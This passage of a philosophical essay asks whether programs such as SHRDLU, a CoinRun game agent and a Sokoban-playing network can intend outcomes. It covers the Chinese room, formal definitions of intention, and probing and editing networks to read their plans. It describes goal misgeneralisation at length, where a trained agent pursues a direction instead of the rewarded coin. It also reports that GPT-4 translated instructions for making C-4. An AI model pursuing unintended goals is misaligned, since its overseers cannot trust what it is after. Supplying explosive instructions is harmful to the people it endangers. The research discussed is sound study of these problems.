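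A defender of SHRDLU could point to Anscombe's own phrase. The goal of having B2 on the table represents B2 as on the table and causes B2 to be there, so it seems to be a cause of what it represents. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees also brings about what its dial indicates, and few people would credit it with practical knowledge. Some readers of Anscombe think she means a different kind of cause, in which the agent's understanding makes the movements the action they are. A hand moving over paper is signing something only if somebody understands what a signature is. In SHRDLU's case, the understanding that makes a change in some numbers count as clearing a cube seems to be Winograd's and the user's.

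### Objections that concern the agent

John Searle gave this suspicion its best-known form in 1980, and he named SHRDLU as one of the programs it applied to. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules the man passes out answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same rules does only what the man does with the characters, so Searle concluded that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

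Searle's Chinese room argument is easy to adapt to SHRDLU. If we replaced B1, RED and GRASP with arbitrary squiggles, a clerk could work through every procedure on paper without suspecting that it had anything to do with blocks.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993, in *Artificial Life*) accepts Searle's argument as a case against the view that the right program produces understanding in whatever runs it. He says it does not prove that a computer understands nothing, since a particular machine might understand because of what it is made of. He adds that the argument fails against a system that really sees. To play the part of such a system, Searle would have to either look at the scene himself, and so would be seeing, or start from symbols that a camera had already produced, and so would be standing in for only part of the system. SHRDLU has no camera, so this exception does not apply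 to it.

Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett replied to Searle in their collection *The Mind's I* (1981). They think that the man is only one component and that any understanding would belong to the whole system. Searle had already answered that the man could memorise the rules, so that there was no system beyond him. Harnad adds that memorising them is about as likely to give the man a second mind that understands Chinese as it is to make him clairvoyant. Hofstadter and Dennett also complain that the story hides the size of the task, because a program that could converse like a Chinese speaker would be so complex that our intuitions about a man shuffling paper are a poor guide to it. This is a fair point about the imaginary Chinese program, but SHRDLU, which occupied about 100K of storage, has very little of that complexity.

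A different objection is that the aims are the designer's. Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes sceptics who see a Mars rover's actions as an extension of its builders' agency, because its design ties it to their intentions. On this view, SHRDLU serves only its designer's aim when it moves the pyramid, as a mousetrap serves only the aim of whoever set it.

An agent can intend to carry out aims that come from somebody else, as an employee does with most of her aims at work. Also, nobody gave SHRDLU the aim of removing the green pyramid. The user's command didn't mention that pyramid, and Winograd had written only a general rule about clearing things. Dennett makes a more ambitious reply in a thought experiment from 1987. Somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has their body frozen and builds a robot to look after it. The robot must find energy and deal with dangers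 that its builder couldn't foresee. Its aims derive from the builder's, but natural selection built people, in much the same sense, to carry their genes into the future. If being designed for another's benefit made aims second-hand, ours would be second-hand too.

Dennett's reply is persuasive about where aims come from, but it does less to settle whether SHRDLU's symbols are about anything. The robot's states would have to track real dangers for centuries, and the robot would be destroyed if they tracked them badly. SHRDLU's symbol for red is connected with other symbols and with a picture on a screen, and Winograd decided that all of this should concern blocks. The same procedures, with other words in the dictionary and other shapes on the screen, could have been about crates in a harbour. The charge of derived intentionality therefore holds against SHRDLU's symbols, though not against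 its goals.

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act at all. On the account she adopted, to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". That takes a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. For example, Oedipus demands that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer, and no further facts about the killer would compel him to think "it was me". Baker concluded that a machine, which only processes information by rules, could never get from facts about a certain machine to thoughts about itself.

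SHRDLU prints "I" and "me", but this would not persuade Baker, since the program's reply routines insert these words. Berkich replies that Baker asks too much of intention. He imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would catch him before he could act. Davidson's account requires only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way, and Berkich argues that the belief must be about the agent but need not involve a concept of oneself. Baker herself later allowed something similar for a dog that digs up a bone. In her view, the dog reasons from its own position without thinking of itself as having one.

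SHRDLU's goals have the same form. MOVEHAND takes a location and doesn't specify whose hand to move, because there is only one. If the dog doesn't need a concept of itself, SHRDLU shouldn't need one either. But Davidson's account also requires beliefs, and he didn't think even animals had them. Berkich therefore removes one reason for saying that SHRDLU could not intend anything, but doesn't answer the previous objection about its symbols.

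### Objections that concern the block

Searle had another argument, which people often confuse with the Chinese room. He wrote that nobody fears a computer simulation of a fire will burn down the neighbourhood, and that there is no more reason to suppose a simulation of understanding understands. Dennett replied that a good simulation of a mathematician produces proofs, and that it would be silly to complain that these are only representations of proofs, because a representation of a proof is itself a proof.

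Both of them are right about their own examples, since proofs are virtual-inclusive and fires are not. SHRDLU's grasping is like the fire, because SHRDLU has never actually grasped anything. But when it works out that the pyramid must be moved before the cube can be, that is like a proof, because somebody with wooden blocks could follow the plan and build the stack. Searle's fire example therefore shows that there was no grasping and no wooden block, but leaves open whether the program had a plan or an intention.

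Harnad resists this division. He describes a simulation of the solar system so detailed that it predicts every position of the planets far into the future. It contains no motion, mass or gravity, only symbols that we can interpret systematically as if they moved and had mass. He calls such a system a symbolic oracle, and he thinks a program that writes letters like a human pen pal is another. He suggests that people make an exception for thinking because it is unobservable, though gravity is unobservable too.

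The computer scientist Chris Langton put the opposite case to Harnad. He imagined a simulation of the early Earth that went on to evolve animals and people, and eventually Langton and Harnad having that same conversation. He asked how Harnad could tell the simulation from the real world if every property of the real world had a counterpart in it. Harnad replied that an object has its properties whether or not anybody interprets it, whereas a description has the corresponding properties only under an interpretation. In a dialogue about the Turing test, Hofstadter has a character take a view closer to Langton's. The character argues that a simulated hurricane damages simulated things, so people who find no hurricane in the simulation are looking in the wrong place.

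Harnad's distinction works well for the block. The entry that gives B1's colour is not red, and digitalists agree, since they say only that B1 is *virtually* red. The distinction settles less about the agent than he suggests. SHRDLU's list of goals directs the hand, whereas a simulated Jupiter only describes a planet that exists elsewhere. To show that nothing in SHRDLU amounts to thinking, Harnad has to return to the Chinese room, as he does. Even if he is right that SHRDLU's block is only interpretable as a block, SHRDLU could still have aims, because an agent can aim at something that does not exist.

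Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of artificial intelligence, objected to how small the scene was. Researchers hoped to start with "micro-worlds" such as the table of blocks and gradually combine them into something like our world. Dreyfus argued that our world isn't made of such self-contained parts. Taking part in business or a game, for example, draws on people's understanding of human life as a whole. In *What Computers Can't Do*, his best-known book, he also argued that intelligence depends on having a body. According to *Post-Embodied AI*, he thought separating intelligence from the body made about as much sense as separating cognition from memory.

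Ownership is a good example. The user tells SHRDLU that they own the blue pyramid but nothing that supports a pyramid. When they ask whether they own the box, it correctly prints "No", because the box has a pyramid in it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed in 1977 that SHRDLU tests whether somebody owns a thing by checking for a label, and does not understand what owning is. He thought it might if it could check how the person had got the thing, for instance by looking for a receipt. Dreyfus doubted that any list of further tests would be enough. The boys in the RuneScape case knew that their victim had worked for his amulet and would mind losing it, and nothing SHRDLU could look up matters to it in that way.

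The same goes for the block. To a child, a block is something to build with, throw or fight over, whereas B1 has only a shape, a size, a colour and a place, and can support things. Dreyfus gives good reason to deny that an aim concerning B1 is a simpler version of a child's aim concerning a toy. But this does not rule out an aim concerning an object with exactly B1's few properties. To rule that out, he needs his claim about bodies and human concerns, which is about the agent rather than the block.

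### Software as a real environment

If the trouble is that SHRDLU's blocks are not really blocks, one remedy is to give a program objects that really are the kind of thing its goals are about. Software can provide such objects. In 1993 Etzioni described operating systems as real-world domains, as part of an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted research on intelligence to begin with mobile robots. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* distinguishes being situated, which means dealing with the world here and now, from being embodied. An airline's reservation system is situated, because it responds to a stream of real requests, but it has no body. Etzioni held that researchers could study complete agents without giving them bodies.

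The argument does not directly support the claim that SHRDLU intends something about its blocks. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) welcome the move away from toy tasks such as stacking blocks, and they call software environments real "in contrast to simulated physical environments". A digitalist could correctly reply that SHRDLU's table is software too, and that the program really does change stored facts. But SHRDLU's goals concern grasping and supporting, which its stored facts only represent, whereas Etzioni and colleagues' program, Rodney, really compresses files.

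Rodney also lacks the complete information that made SHRDLU's facts so hard to get wrong. Other people on the same computers rename and delete files, so Rodney's stored information is often out of date, and no program could list every file on the network anyway. Etzioni and colleagues therefore let a statement be true, false or unknown, and they distinguish between goals that Rodney may achieve by any means and goals that it must achieve by finding out what is already true. Suppose a user wants to delete the file named "core-dump" and Rodney has to find it. Without that distinction, Rodney could rename any file "core-dump", such as the draft of a paper. That file would then fit the description, and the user would lose the paper.

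Here a goal concerns one particular object, and the program can act on the wrong one. This is much more like aiming at something than anything SHRDLU does with its blocks. But the file's name still gets its meaning from people, and Searle's clerk could follow Rodney's rules too. The objections about the block don't apply in a real environment, but most of the objections about the agent remain.

The two programs would also respond differently to a change in their surroundings. SHRDLU can handle any arrangement of its own blocks and even new words. When the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program clears off a cube and builds one. But if SHRDLU were connected to a physical arm and a block slipped from the grip, its stored facts would still place the block in the hand, and it would go on building the stack with a piece missing. Rodney checks whether its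 commands have worked. If one fails, or runs without achieving its goal, Rodney goes back and tries another way.

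## CoinRun and which object a trained agent pursues

Unlike SHRDLU, a neural network trained by reward has no list of goals that anyone can read, so people usually infer what it is pursuing from its behavior. In the video game CoinRun, this inference can go wrong even when the agent plays very well.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. Only the coin brings a reward, and the level ends when the character gets it, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps. A program can generate any number of different levels, which makes it hard to succeed by memorising a route.

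In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall. They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent dodged enemies and got to the end of the level as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent keeps the abilities it learned in training but pursues something other than what the training rewarded. If the agent had walked into the first enemy, it would also have missed the coin, but nobody would have concluded that it was pursuing something else. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin.

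Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. The coin often lies on the agent's route, and a crude rule that keeps moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50% of levels. They attribute the 3.63-point difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, and they show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used another baseline, the rate at which a character would run into an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that baseline predicts, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

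A small change in the training levels can change which object the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent pursued coins anywhere.

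### A direction, a colour or a picture of a key

If the agent is not pursuing the coin, it might be moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of every level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went through and kept going right. So it seems to have been pursuing a direction rather than an object.

Something similar happened in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. An agent that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

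In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line whose location changed from maze to maze, so it could not rely on location. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. During training, the agent had been heading for something yellow, for a line and for a yellow line, and nothing in its experience favoured one of these descriptions over the others. This matters because an intention aims at its object under a description. The test suggests that colour guided the agent more than shape did, but brightness or size might also have guided it, because the test did not vary them separately.

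In one game, the agent gets a reward for every chest it opens and uses up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. A corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach those pictures.

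The RuneScape attackers would not have made this mistake, because a picture of the amulet would have been useless to them. The maze agent seems to have pursued things that looked like keys, whether or not they could open anything. If it had an aim concerning keys, the aim was not about keys as the game's players understand them.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The discussion so far has relied on an informal sense of what an agent is after, but several researchers have tried to define it exactly. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one definition in 2018, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) restates before criticising it. On this definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it chose its policy in order to influence the matter in question, the policy can lead to that outcome, and the policy can't lead to a better one.

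Ward and colleagues object to the 2018 definition with the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and scores whenever the user keeps watching. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best score, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome, because no other scores as high, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce.

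Their own definition starts from the idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice, for example, waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

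This concerns the intention with which somebody acts, and it agrees with the first section about the man paid to pump poisoned water. He would want to pump even if the household were going to be poisoned anyway, so he does not pump with the intention of poisoning them. This does not settle whether he poisons them intentionally.

The simple definition needs two changes. People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and she would still give if one of these were guaranteed anyway. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, provided that no smaller set would be enough to change the decision. This excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter. The definition must also specify the circumstances in which an outcome is intended, because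 an outcome the agent wants can happen by chance. For example, a spy sends submarines false signals to lead them into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine wanders into the mines by itself. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it.

In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another, π′. *U* is the total value to the agent of what happens, *Y* is a set of outcomes and *W* is a set of circumstances. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in *Y*, in the circumstances *W*, if for some π′

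expected *U* under π ≤ expected *U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* at the values that π would have given it,

and if no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* satisfies this. Ward and colleagues prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is then an actual cause of whatever it intentionally causes. This deals with the sleeping user. They also prove that an outcome can be intended only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. Means lie on such a path, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans.

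All this depends on the agent's beliefs and values, which nobody can simply read off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, in which an observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does, rather than asking whether another policy would be just as good. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy however the observer intervenes and switches policies only when it gains something.

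Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the ordinary agent, it still goes on to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. This applies their definition loosely, because Langosco and colleagues report putting the coin in random places, and even a coin directly in front of the agent is not guaranteed, only easy to get. Ward and colleagues also concede that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible. They take the evidence to establish that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for what the ordinary agent did.

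### A corridor with numbers

To illustrate the definition, suppose an agent stands in a corridor whose last tile is five moves to its right, and each move is worth −0.1 to it. On one hypothesis, touching the coin is worth 1 to the agent and reaching the end is worth nothing in itself. On the other, reaching the end is worth 1 and touching the coin is worth nothing in itself.

| Situation | What the agent does | Total if it values the coin | Total if it values the end |
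|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the last tile | Walks to the end | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin on the last tile | Stays put | 0 | 0 |
| Coin guaranteed anyway | Stays put | 1 | 0 |
| Coin one tile to the left | Walks to the end | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin one tile to the left | Steps left | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The first two rows describe training. Under both hypotheses, walking to the end is better than staying put by the same amount, so both kinds of agent walk. We couldn't learn which kind we had by watching the agent in these corridors, however many we watched.

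The third row applies the definition to the outcome of touching the coin. If an agent that values the coin were sure to get it anyway, it could stay put and get 1 instead of 0.5, so it walks in order to touch the coin. An agent that values reaching the end would get nothing by staying put, even if it were sure to get the coin, so it touches the coin only as a side effect.

The agent intends to reach the end whether it values the end or the coin. If it values the coin, reaching the end is a means, because anything that put the agent on the last tile would also give it the coin. It would therefore be wrong to say that an agent trained in these corridors must intend only one of the two.

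The two kinds of agent behave differently only in the last two rows, where one steps left and the other walks right. This difference depends on where the coin is moved. If it were two tiles to the right, both agents would touch it, but one would stop there and the other would walk on. An agent following a rule that ignores coins can collect them this way in more than half of the levels.

The penalty for moving also matters here. Without it, an agent with a guaranteed coin would score 1 whether it walked or not, and might keep walking out of indifference. An observer would then miss a real intention, which is why Ward and colleagues need the second of their two conditions. CoinRun has no penalty for moving, but Langosco and colleagues discounted later rewards by 0.1% per step, which has a similar though weaker effect.

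Because training leaves both hypotheses open, Armstrong and colleagues designed a remedy that asks a person to choose between them. Their proprietary method, ACE, let an agent look at 50 of the changed levels without reward and then produced two candidates for what the reward might have been for, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical picture for each. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both candidates. The company that reports these figures also developed the method. Still, the experiment illustrates how little information the original training lacked, since a person could supply it with a single yes-or-no answer.

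### Intending without predicting

The ordinary CoinRun agent is a poor candidate for intention for another reason. Its training is "model-free": it learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward, without learning to predict what will happen next. Its network receives one picture at a time and has no memory, so it lacks the internal state *z* that many agents carry from step to step. Someone with an intention in Bratman's sense would settle on going right, but this agent only responds to each new picture with another move in that direction.

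Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can still intend outcomes. They compare these agents to people acting quickly and by habit, which psychologists sometimes call System 1 thinking. A driver who changes gear without thinking about it does so intentionally, and Davidson also denied that intentional action always follows deliberation.

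Ashton and Franklin then turn to the legal theorist R. A. Duff, who holds that someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent trained by reward could be said to want whatever brings the reward. Its experience has made it more likely to act in ways that lead to that outcome, which might count as belief. Ashton and Franklin wonder whether this stretches the idea of belief too far.

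In CoinRun, the agent runs past the coin, even though only the coin brought a reward. This suggests that the argument goes wrong at an earlier step, when it is inferred from the reward that the agent wants the coin. The mistake seems to be assuming that the agent came to pursue what its trainers rewarded.

Duff has another formula that avoids this problem. An agent intends an effect if, when it acts, it would regard the action as a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest a test based on disappointment to apply this formula to agents with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. They don't work out the test, but presumably an outcome would count as intended if the estimate dropped when the outcome didn't occur.

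Langosco and colleagues have the data for such a test. They trained two connected networks, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A missing coin would therefore not have disappointed this agent. With the permeable wall, though, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, while the actor continued through it. The disappointment test therefore suggests that the agent aims for the wall, but its moves suggest that it aims to go right.

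It seems reasonable to judge by the agent's moves, because the critic helps to train the actor but does not choose what it does. The mismatch still makes it harder to speak of the agent's "own eyes". Ashton and Franklin conclude more cautiously that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. That would not tell us which object the CoinRun agent pursues, since the coin and the end of the level are always in the same place during training.

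### How close an agent comes to the best policy

Filip Cano Córdoba and others have developed a different measure for investigating accidents. In their example, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and somebody needs to know whether its policy was aimed at collisions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a model of the situation to calculate three probabilities of reaching the event: *P*, under the agent's own policy, and *P*max and *P*min, under the policies that make the event most and least likely. They define

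scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

For instance, if the best policy would reach the end of a CoinRun level 95% of the time, the worst policy 5% and the agent's own policy 86%, the scope of agency is 0.90 and the intention quotient is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The agent had a lot of influence over whether it reached the end, and it used nearly all of that influence to get there. If the scope of agency is small, little can be concluded from the quotient, because the agent could hardly affect the outcome.

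Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients over a whole sequence of states, giving more weight to the moments when the agent had more influence. A result above an upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the result falls between the two, they generate similar scenarios, such as one in which the car drives more slowly, and recalculate. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, keeps both measures and uses them to work out who is responsible after a system has done harm.

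In a training level of CoinRun, the quotients for the coin and for the end are practically the same, as one would expect from the corridor. Moving the coin separates them, but not always clearly. If a perfect player could get nearly every coin and a player avoiding coins could miss nearly all of them, the figures from Armstrong and colleagues would put their standard agent's quotient for the coin at very roughly 0.59. The crude rule of going right regardless of where the coins are would get about 0.55. A middling quotient may therefore depend more on where the coins lie than on the agent.

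The measure also does not distinguish aims from side effects. Bob's fire makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as he could make it, so his quotient for destroying it is the highest possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to measure evidence, and in an accident inquiry a high quotient would be a good reason to look further. But to decide what Bob intended, we would still have to ask what he would have done if the insurers had paid him anyway.

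### The intentional stance and frames of reference

All these methods treat intention as something we can find in patterns of behaviour. Daniel Dennett has given the best-known defence of that approach. He distinguishes three ways of understanding a system. From the physical stance, we look at what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it is designed to do. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act accordingly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes him to hold roughly that we should regard a system as an agent when this is the most useful way to understand it.

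The CoinRun agent fits this view fairly well. Nobody could predict its moves from the voltages in a chip. Someone who takes the design stance will predict that it goes for the coin, because its makers trained it to collect coins, and will be wrong when the coin is moved. Attributing to it a desire to go right, and some knowledge of enemies and gaps, gives mostly correct predictions wherever the coin is.

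Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compared how well a path through a grid could be explained by an "agent" pursuing some goal or by a "device" following a fixed rule for responding to whatever is in front of it. They made up the paths instead of taking them from trained networks. A path to the goal's former position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, the same as a path to its true position. The probability was 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. So the method distinguishes pursuing a wrong goal from having no goal, though they admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

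Abel and colleagues argue that no such result can be absolute. In their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt what it does to what it receives. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes beforehand, and they call these choices together a frame of reference. Goals are the clearest case. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since no action could then be a mistake.

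The point about adaptation applies to the coin test. After training, the agent's network processes the same picture in the same way every time. In one frame of reference this is a fixed rule that never adapts, while in another the agent adapts if it moves differently when the coin is elsewhere. The behavioural definition of intention needs the second frame. Where we draw the agent's boundary also matters, because if we count the critic as part of the CoinRun agent, the agent's moves and valuations disagree.

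Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose the ground, the train is either moving or not. Similarly, once we settle which network we mean and what counts as a change in behaviour, whether the agent turns back for the coin is a matter of fact. We can also have good reasons for a choice, such as leaving out the critic because it takes no part in choosing moves. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might select frames by how well they let us predict and explain, which would return us to Dennett's approach.

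### What behaviour leaves undecided

The CoinRun agent might want the coin but assume that coins are always at the right-hand end. It would then run past the moved coin exactly as it does now, like somebody searching the usual drawer for keys that lie in plain view on the table. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on a fixed coin may not recognise it elsewhere. Moving the coin therefore cannot show whether the agent wants the coin and has a false belief about it, or simply wants to reach the right-hand end. Further tests might, such as placing a coin at both ends and seeing whether the agent ever stops for the nearer one. But one can always explain a new result by attributing a different false belief to the agent, although the explanation becomes less plausible each time.

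Ward and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, which is plausible. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that its beliefs may have changed, because it hadn't registered what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that its goals may have changed, because the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

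Some distinct goals always lead to the same behaviour. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Both call for much the same behaviour, but they may lead a person to plan differently. Abel and Ho regard them as different representations with the same meaning. That may not satisfy someone who wants to know what an agent's states are about, because eating out and cooking are different things to think about.

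The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if another heater keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by the behavioural definition it intended the room to be at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact to look for. But if an intention requires a state that is about its object and guides the movement, a change in behaviour is only a sign that the system may have such a state.

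To find such a state, researchers have to look inside the network and interfere with it. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues redirected a maze-solving agent by editing its network's internal activity. This comes much closer to showing that a state produces the behaviour in the right way, though it does not show that the network computes its route in advance.

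## A Sokoban player and the evidence for plans inside a network

Agents that play Sokoban provide better evidence that a network works out its route in advance. In this puzzle, the player walks around a small warehouse and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, as in the first section's grid world. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer solve the puzzle.

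*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) both study a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The puzzles have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the puzzle.

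The training is model-free, as in CoinRun, so nobody gives the network a planner or a model of what pushing does. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this network has a memory. Each of its three layers stores a list of numbers for every square of the board and carries it over from move to move. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and researchers call each update a tick. The internal state *z* is therefore a stack of grids with the same layout as the board, which makes it easier to look for states about particular places.

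Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more puzzles when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. One would expect this of a player that plans, but Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

### Reading future pushes

To look for a plan, Bush and colleagues labeled every square with the direction in which the next box to leave it would go, or "never" if no box would leave it again. These labels can be completed only after the game is over. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers a layer stores for that square. The probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, probably too few to solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes given the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, which implies that the network had already worked out where the boxes would go.

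Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar probe on the hardest set of puzzles. It scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed pushes and predicted pushes that never happened, and it predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. A probe for the agent's own steps scored 72.3.

If we draw the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, they mostly form chains that connect boxes to targets. The chains change while the network is still computing. In one of Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the arrows at first lead a box down a corridor, which is the shortest way to a target. But the box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get behind it to keep pushing or reach another box beyond it. A few ticks later, the arrows lead the box along a longer route. In other puzzles, two chains end at the same target until one of them switches to a free target. When the researchers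 blocked a route with a new wall during a game, the arrows changed to avoid it.

More computing time also improves the arrows. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well. The agent sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that about three quarters of these early circles disappeared if they first made the agent wait for six steps. The arrows also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other games.

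### How the chains grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism and found that one can read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, and 20 of them each track box pushes in one direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right.

Activity in these grids starts next to the boxes and targets. The network's connections then extend it into chains, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the chains meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a chain and erase it, so a different chain can grow. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

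It is debatable whether this amounts to comparing plans. Bush and colleagues liken it to a search that works from both ends and evaluates routes as it goes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the most valuable, because they could not find an estimate of a plan's value. The 2025 paper suggests that the strength of a chain works somewhat like such an estimate.

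One of its experiments shows how rough the estimate is. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer route, but when that route was three squares short instead, it took the shorter one. So the network usually takes short routes because their chains are complete sooner, even though its training penalized every step.

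### Changing the plan

The arrows might still be only predictions, because a network could predict its own moves without using those predictions to choose them. Altering the arrows should change what the agent does if they are a plan, but not if they are only predictions.

Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 puzzles in which a box could reach its target by a short route, which the agent normally takes, or a long one. They edited the network's memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the box's first square along the long route, but left the rest of the long route for the network to fill in. After edits to the third layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% after random edits of similar size. The evidence from the first layer is weaker, with rates of 56.2% and 31.5%.

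In another 200 puzzles, the agent itself had a short and a long path to the part of the board with the boxes. Edits made it take the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. Random edits also worked in roughly 30% of these cases, though their success rates varied widely.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test by editing single decisions in ordinary difficult puzzles. They also trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next.

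| What the edit was meant to change | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked on average | Edits that worked in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
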